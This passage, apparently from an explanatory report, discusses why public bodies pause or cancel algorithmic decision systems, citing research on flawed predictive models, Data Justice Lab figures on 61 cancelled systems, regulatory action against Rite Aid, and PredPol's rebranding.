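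These flaws undercut the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, so Wang and colleagues say the approach fails "on its own terms". They tested this by reviewing 387 reports, articles and other texts. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer must show how it avoids the flaws.

When a model is stopped, someone still has to make the decisions, and people may do worse than the model did. When Amsterdam stopped its welfare model, screening went back to caseworkers whom the city's own figures had shown to be biased. American judges have treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Removing a flawed model without checking what will replace it could therefore increase the harm.

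That reply justifies a comparison, but not a presumption in favour of the model. Wang and colleagues allow a developer to prove its case, and a pilot with a comparison group would be a good way to do so. The comparison should also include options that don't rely on individual predictions, such as extra support for everyone in a struggling school. The burden of proof should be heaviest where a wrong prediction leads to punishment, because the person flagged is harmed by the mistake. An unproven model used only to offer extra tutoring wastes money but does less damage.

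### Why organisations cancel systems

Doubts about whether a system works have ended more projects than concern about bias has. Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The table shows the most common factors in these decisions, and more than one can apply to a system.

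| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's or politicians' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |

Half of the systems were already in use when the agency stopped them. A government review or legal challenge contributed to 18 of those 31 decisions, and critical media coverage to 17. The list comes from public documents and experts' suggestions, so it leaves out projects that agencies dropped quietly, perhaps because a pilot failed. It therefore can't show how often systems fail, and it probably overstates the role of the press.

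Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system did so voluntarily, but often only after public pressure. Oregon had been working on a child-welfare model for four years when the Associated Press published a story about such tools, and the state decided to drop it within two weeks. Consumer products tended to be abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people who did not know about them. Court cases took years. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home care had been cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to get their settlement.

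A regulator can also order a company to stop using a system. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years because of the risks to consumers. The order did not depend on a customer discovering the system and paying for a lawsuit. But the ban was temporary, and other shops could go on using the technology.

Stopping one deployer does not necessarily stop the vendor either. The policies that Johnson and colleagues examined banned the use of systems, but not their development. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another company acquired some of Geolitica's technology and still maintains versions of the software. In Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement, so the vendor had little financial reason to warn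 its other customers.

The deployer also needs a way to do the work without the model. After courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to design a new process in a hurry and train people to assess patients. The benefit office can prepare by keeping enough experienced caseworkers to screen claims by hand and including their cost in the model's budget from the start.
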